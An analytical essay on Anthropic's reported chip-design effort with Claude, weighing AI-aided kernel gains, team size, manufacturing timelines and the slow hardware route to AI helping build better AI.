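*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to a way of computing with encrypted data. One kernel became about 1.3 times as fast and another 1.18 times as fast. The first gain came mainly from splitting an array of numbers into two smaller ones, which the compiler handled more efficiently. Human engineers would have had great difficulty finding this change. OpenAI saw gains of up to 1.8 times on Jalapeño, so the evidence that AI helps is stronger for kernels than for most stages of chip design.

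### Whether 15 people can be enough

Anthropic's team of 15 could not design a large accelerator alone, even with Claude, but a design partner, reportedly Broadcom, would do much of the work. OpenAI, which also had Broadcom's help, needed a team of 40. Anthropic is at a much earlier stage, and its team will probably grow.

AI agents seem to help most with the parts of chip design that Anthropic plans to do itself, such as writing the logic, because hardware code and its tests are text that software can check. The limit may be how much the engineers can review. AMD expects that as AI speeds up routine work, progress will depend more on the quality of ideas and the speed of decisions. Even if Claude can propose 50 versions of a circuit overnight, the two or three people who understand that circuit still have to choose one and take responsibility for it.

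AI does little to shorten manufacturing and physical testing. At OpenAI, these stages and the slow start of volume production will take about 24 of the 40 months from the first hiring to producing chips in large numbers. If AI had halved the other 16 months, the total would have fallen only to 32 months. AI could also save some time later by helping engineers trace faults and tune software.

Claude may help most by preventing mistakes. If a serious error in the first silicon would cause a nine-month delay, and better verification cut the chance of one from 60 percent to 30 percent, Anthropic would save 2.7 months on average. Making a nine-month design stage 30 percent shorter would save the same amount. Investors are more likely to hear about a shorter design stage, though, because it is hard to show that an error was prevented.

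### Chips for Claude's successors

If Claude helps design a better chip, later versions of Claude can run and train on it, and may then design an even better one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three kinds of such feedback, in which AI improves its own software, improves chip technology or increases chip production. The delays differ greatly, as the table shows for Anthropic. The times are rough estimates based on OpenAI's schedule and the usual time to build a factory.

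| Type of feedback | Example at Anthropic | Time until later models benefit widely |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Claude writes a faster kernel for TPUs | Days to months, including testing |
| Chip technology | Claude improves or checks the logic of a new chip | About two to three years |
| Chip production | AI helps to build and run more factories | Several years, and mostly outside Anthropic's control |

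New versions of Claude come out much faster than new chips do. Anthropic's job posting of July 2026 mentions Claude Opus 4.8, and by October researchers were designing processors with Opus 5.5. If Anthropic's chip reaches data centres in large numbers at the end of 2029, it will run models many versions newer than the one that helped design it.

The delay also limits how much each improvement adds per year. A chip that is twice as efficient but takes three years to arrive improves efficiency by 26 percent a year. A company can release chips more often by starting each one before it finishes the last, as OpenAI does, but each design would still rely on what the company's AI could do two or three years before the chip arrived. Google finished its first TPU in 15 months, but *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* explains that the designers saved time by omitting hardware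 support for sparse models, in which many of the weights are zero.

This kind of feedback is a large part of Anthropic's plans. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. On that reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it failed to do this. For the next few years, most of this feedback would have to come through software, because the chip will not exist in large numbers.

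The first chip would also be too small a part of Anthropic's computing to make much difference. The reported first run would add only about 3.5 percent to the capacity in Anthropic's largest agreements, so if Claude helped make each of those chips 10 percent faster, the total would rise by about 0.35 percent.
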